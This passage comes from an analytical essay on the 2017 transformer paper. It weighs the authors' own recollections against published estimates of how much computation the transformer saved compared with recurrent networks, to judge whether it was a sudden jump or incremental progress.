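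The authors' memories of how other researchers received the paper also differ. Shazeer told Garfinkle in 2024 that it came out to "crickets" (the word may be Garfinkle's, since she doesn't put it in quotation marks). Uszkoreit remembers interest growing from June onwards. By December, he says, the crowd at their poster was so large that security staff had to move the authors out of the hall, and they were hoarse by the end of the evening. Both could be right if Shazeer meant the first weeks, or the public outside the field. Uszkoreit says the interest was still "very specific", although some of the field's leading figures came by to tell them the work was cool. If his memory is accurate, specialists recognised the paper as important within six months, years before the public had reason to notice it.

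## Do their accounts describe a sudden jump or one step among many?

The discontinuity and incremental readings differ on whether the idea was new, whether others would soon have found it, and how much it improved language models. An invention can be incremental in some of these respects and a jump in others. For example, a laboratory could build a network entirely from known parts, a few months ahead of its rivals, and still cut the cost of training by a factor of fifty. The authors have commented on all three questions, often without saying which one they meant.

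### Was the idea new?

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio had used attention for translation in 2014, so it is not literally true that attention was "the big new invention of the transformer", as Kaiser called it in his October 2025 talk for OpenAI. In their network, an RNN processed the source sentence in both directions and kept a state for every word. Before the decoder produced each word, a small network scored all these states for relevance, and the decoder received their weighted average. The transformer does almost the same calculation. The main difference is that it doesn't use an RNN to produce the states being averaged.

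For their 2016 entailment paper, Uszkoreit, Ankur Parikh, Oscar Täckström and Dipanjan Das built a network without an RNN. It used attention to match the words of one sentence with those of another, compared each match separately and added up the results. They pointed out that this was easy to run in parallel. The network beat earlier systems on a standard test with almost ten times fewer weights. An optional step, attention within each sentence, raised accuracy from 86.3 to 86.8 percent.

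A year before the transformer, one of the eight authors had already published self-attention without recurrence and noticed that it suited parallel hardware. But the 2016 network only had to choose among three labels (the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither). It made little use of word order and could not write sentences. To build a network that could, the team still needed many stacked layers, a position signal and a decoder that could not look ahead at later words.

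Kaiser's remark is easier to defend if he meant that attention had replaced the RNN's state. That is close to the narrow claim in the 2017 paper, and the earlier work doesn't contradict it.

In the same talk, Kaiser placed the transformer in a series that runs from RNNs to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. He used a picture from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, of two overlapping circles, one for computationally powerful models and the other for models that learn well. Deep RNNs were the first models in both circles, in 2014, and researchers have since been pushing more powerful models into the overlap. Kaiser called this "a huge effort by the whole community".

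Kaiser's series has only three members in about ten years, and he describes large steps between them, so it fits the incremental reading less well than it first seems to. He said that models of the GPT-4 generation scored about 13 percent on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, while o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model, scored 83 percent. Reasoning models are usually transformers themselves, so they extended the transformer, whereas the transformer replaced the RNN. Kaiser also helped invent reasoning models, so he has some reason to rank them with the transformer.

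The outline of a 2025 podcast with Kaiser, *The Brain Behind OpenAI & Google*, includes the question "Did they invent or discover Transformers?" His October talk gives some support to both answers. He used the word "invention", but he also told a questioner that researchers had arrived at models that learn well "by trying a lot of tricks", and compared this to building planes without a theory of aerodynamics. If he is right, the team discovered how well the design worked, even though they had chosen its main idea deliberately. The show notes for FirstMark's *Inside the Paper That Changed AI Forever* (2025), an interview with Gomez, go further and say the team "accidentally" stumbled into a breakthrough. That is the show's wording, not Gomez's, and it doesn't fit the contribution footnote, which describes a deliberate effort to replace RNNs.

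### Would others soon have found it?

In 2025 Patel asked Shazeer and Dean about an old debate in the history of science, over whether big ideas are "in the air" and therefore more or less inevitable. Shazeer answered that "it does feel like it's in the air". He mentioned the neural Turing machine, a 2014 design in which a network reads from and writes to a separate memory, and other attention work that let networks look things up in a store of keys and values. He added, "in some sense, you need some group to go do it."

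The first half of this answer supports the incremental reading less than it seems to. The phrase was Patel's, and they had just been discussing next-word prediction, so "it" may have meant language modelling in general, though Shazeer's examples suggest he was thinking at least partly of the transformer. Dean preferred to say that many ideas are "partially in the air". In his account, a researcher takes several existing ideas, finds that part of the problem is still unsolved, and has to solve it.

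Jacob Goldstein, host of What's Your Problem?, similarly told listeners that lots of researchers had been working on related things, but the key idea seemed to come from Uszkoreit.

Bahdanau explained more specifically how attention itself came about in an email that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in December 2024. As an intern in Bengio's laboratory, Bahdanau doubted that a network could fit a whole sentence into one vector. He remembered his eyes moving back and forth between the two texts during translation exercises at school, and he let the decoder learn which parts of the source sentence to use. About six weeks after his team's paper, Alex Graves and colleagues at DeepMind published the neural Turing machine. Bahdanau says it contained exactly the same idea, reached for quite different reasons. He considers attention nearly obvious and thinks other people would have found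 it soon anyway.

Two groups finding the same mechanism within two months is good evidence that researchers were close to finding attention in 2014, but it doesn't show that they were close to the transformer. Bahdanau writes in the same email that he had not foreseen that attention could be the core operation of a network, and that when he saw the 2017 paper he told his labmates RNNs were dead. He understood attention as well as anyone, yet nearly three years passed before anyone published a translation model with attention as its core operation.

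By 2017, though, rivals were close to a similar design. Facebook's ConvS2S, published in May, a month before the transformer, had no recurrence and used attention in every layer of its decoder. It still relied on convolution, but Jones and Vaswani say the Google team's own model did too for a time. Another laboratory could also have tried removing the convolutions. Someone would probably have published something close to a transformer within a year or two, but this is a guess, and Shazeer's remark adds little support for it.

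### Steam engines and successors

At the 2024 panel, Shazeer compared RNNs to the steam engine and transformers to internal combustion, according to NVIDIA. He said people could have carried out the industrial revolution with steam, but "it would just have been a pain". Polosukhin joked that they were now waiting for fusion.

The history is a little loose, since steam did power much of the industrial revolution, but Shazeer clearly means that RNNs would eventually have got us to something like today's AI, with more trouble and expense. Someone who sees the transformer as a sudden jump could reply that a big enough difference in expense decides what anyone attempts. Suppose a transformer costs $100 million to train and an equally good RNN needs fifty times as much computation. The RNN would cost $5 billion, and a laboratory that was unsure of the result would probably never train it. The comparison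 therefore can't settle much without an estimate of how much more the RNN would have cost.

The authors' wish for a successor also suggests that they think the design can be improved. Gomez said he had wanted something better since the day after the team submitted the paper, according to VentureBeat's *'Attention is All You Need' creators look beyond Transformers at Nvidia GTC*. He hopes for a replacement that is ten times better, and thinks that sharing weights more often could alone make models about ten times smaller. Jones told the panel that the original model is probably no longer the most powerful one available, but that a replacement has to be "clearly, obviously better" to displace it. Gomez agreed that quality isn't enough. He said the transformer spread partly because people got excited about it, and that any successor would have to excite them too.

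If Jones and Gomez are right, the transformer's dominance today is poor evidence of how large the original gain was, because that dominance comes partly from habit and money already spent. The transformer itself passed Jones's test when it displaced the LSTM. But the LSTM had far less investment behind it in 2017 than the transformer has now, so the transformer needed a smaller advantage to replace it.

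According to the notes to Unsupervised Learning's *AI Research Legend’s Honest Assessment of Where We Are*, Kaiser is a strong believer in how far transformers have taken the field but is undecided on whether they can generalise the way people do.

### Estimates from published results

None of the eight has estimated the gain for language models as a whole, but outside researchers have tried. They usually measure it by how much more computation the older design would need to do equally well, so a gain of 10 means that an LSTM needs ten times as many operations to match a transformer.

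Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated this from about 231 language models that researchers had published between 2012 and 2023. They compared the models by their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word of a standard text. Their formula is:

*L* = *A* / *N*ᵅ + *B* / *D*ᵝ

Here *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the amount of training text, both adjusted upwards for each year of progress in methods. *A*, *B*, α and β are constants the researchers fitted to the data. To isolate the transformer's effect, they multiplied the right-hand side by another constant, below 1, for the 103 transformers in the data but not for the other 127 networks.

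In the best fit, transformers had a loss 4.6 percent lower than other networks of the same size and date. Loss falls very slowly as computation grows, so Ho and colleagues calculated that another design would need 7.2 times as much computation to make up the difference, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 3.3 to 45.7.

They also estimated that all improvements in methods together halved the computation needed for a given loss about every 8.4 months. At that rate, a factor of 7.2 equals nearly two years of ordinary progress, and the interval runs from a little over one year to almost four. By this estimate, the transformer did lift language models above the trend, but not by the decade or more that some descriptions of it might suggest.

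Ho and colleagues also checked whether progress sped up after particular years. They found a pronounced difference at the start of 2017 but not at the other dates they tried, and concluded that there was no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up. This is weak evidence against a jump. They acknowledge that their data could not reliably detect smaller changes. They were also testing for a faster rate of progress, whereas a single large improvement would raise the level and could leave the rate unchanged.

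The transformer may also have contributed to gains that this method credits to model size. Ho and colleagues attributed 79 percent of the improvement between a 2016 LSTM and a 2018 transformer to larger models, and only about 21 percent to better methods and data. But they point out that the transformer may have made it easier to use more computation effectively.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports Parker Whitfill's objection that the study's method treats all laboratories as equally good at any given date. This assumption could make the estimated rate of progress as much as nine times too high. If ordinary progress was slower and the estimate of 7.2 still holds, the transformer was worth more than two years of ordinary progress, which would support the view that it was a sudden jump.

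### Does the gain grow with scale?

Ho and colleagues' formula gives the transformer the same percentage advantage at every size, so it could hardly have shown a gain that rises steeply with computation. The gain it calculates rises only from 6.6 at 10²² operations to 7.2 at 10²⁵.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained a plain one-layer LSTM and a modern transformer at a range of sizes, from about 1.6 million weights to between 20 and 30 million, and tuned both in the same way. The transformer's loss fell faster than the LSTM's as computation increased.

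Suppose the reducible loss, which more training can remove, falls as *C*⁻ᵃ for the LSTM and as *C*⁻ᵇ for the transformer, where *C* is the amount of computation. The transformer's gain is then proportional to *C* to the power 1 − *a*/*b*. If *a* and *b* are equal, the gain is constant. If *a* is three quarters of *b*, the gain grows as the fourth root of *C*, so ten thousand times as much computation makes it ten times as large.

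| Study | Basis | Scale | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Fit to published models | 10²² operations | 6.6 |
| Ho and colleagues | Fit to published models | 10²⁵ operations | 7.2 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Experiment | Small models, easier target | 7.9 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Experiment | Small models, harder target | 29 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Extrapolation | Typical for 2017 | 77 |
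| Gundlach and colleagues | Extrapolation | Typical for 2023 | 352 |

Gundlach and colleagues describe their figure of 77 as slightly larger than earlier estimates, and attribute an estimate of 60 to Ho and colleagues. But Ho and colleagues' own estimate is 7.2, so the two estimates differ much more than Gundlach and colleagues suggest. Ho and colleagues do cite a gain of 61 from Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who compared the 2017 transformer with a translation system from 2014. That number therefore includes three years of other improvements.

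The experiments are good evidence that the gain grows among small models, but the last two rows of the table are much less certain. As Epoch AI points out, the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations, and the paper extrapolates from them across about five orders of magnitude, so a small error in either exponent would greatly change the result. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that a more thorough search for good LSTM settings might narrow the gap. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) says that research from 2025 has shown "conclusively" that progress in algorithms mostly favours large scales, but that word is too strong if it refers to these experiments.

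The size of the gain also depends on which RNN is compared. The improved RNN that Chen and colleagues built in 2018 needed about twice the big transformer's chip time for similar scores, a gain of roughly 2, far below 77. But their RNN already had multi-head attention and layer normalisation, while Gundlach and colleagues used a plain LSTM. Much of the larger gain may therefore come from attention and the techniques around it, and less from dropping recurrence. The tasks also differed, and a transformer benefits less from its direct access to distant words when sentences are short.

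However, the estimates in the table count only operations. They leave out the time an RNN's chips spend waiting for data, which is Shazeer's main point. For a laboratory paying for chips by the hour, the gain in 2017 was probably larger than the estimates show.

If the gain does grow with scale, whether the transformer looks like a sudden jump or steady progress depends partly on what we measure against. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of similar transformers, each trained with more computation than the last. The models' efficiency improves by about 63 percent a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against a standard transformer of the same scale. One invention from 2017 could thus appear on a graph as years of smooth progress, simply because laboratories kept spending more on computation.

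They estimate that the switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72 percent of the gains they could reconstruct up to 2023, on a logarithmic scale. The changes they tested to the transformer's components made little difference by comparison. They conclude that progress has come more in jumps than a smooth trend implies. But they left out most improvements in training data, which may matter a great deal. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* compared models and datasets from after GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. It says a naive interpretation of the result is that better data engineering produced most of the progress from 2019 to 2024. This doesn't measure the transformer's own gain, but it is consistent with steady improvement in data after 2017.

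A gain that grows with scale would also have been harder for other laboratories to notice. Dean told Patel that it helps to test many ideas at a thousandth of full size and then scale up the promising ones. Gundlach and colleagues warn that such tests can make an important idea look modest. This probably wouldn't have happened with the transformer, since it showed a gain of nearly 8 even in Gundlach and colleagues' smallest comparison. But a rival who tested it against a well-tuned RNN on short sentences might have seen a gain closer to 2 and dropped the idea.
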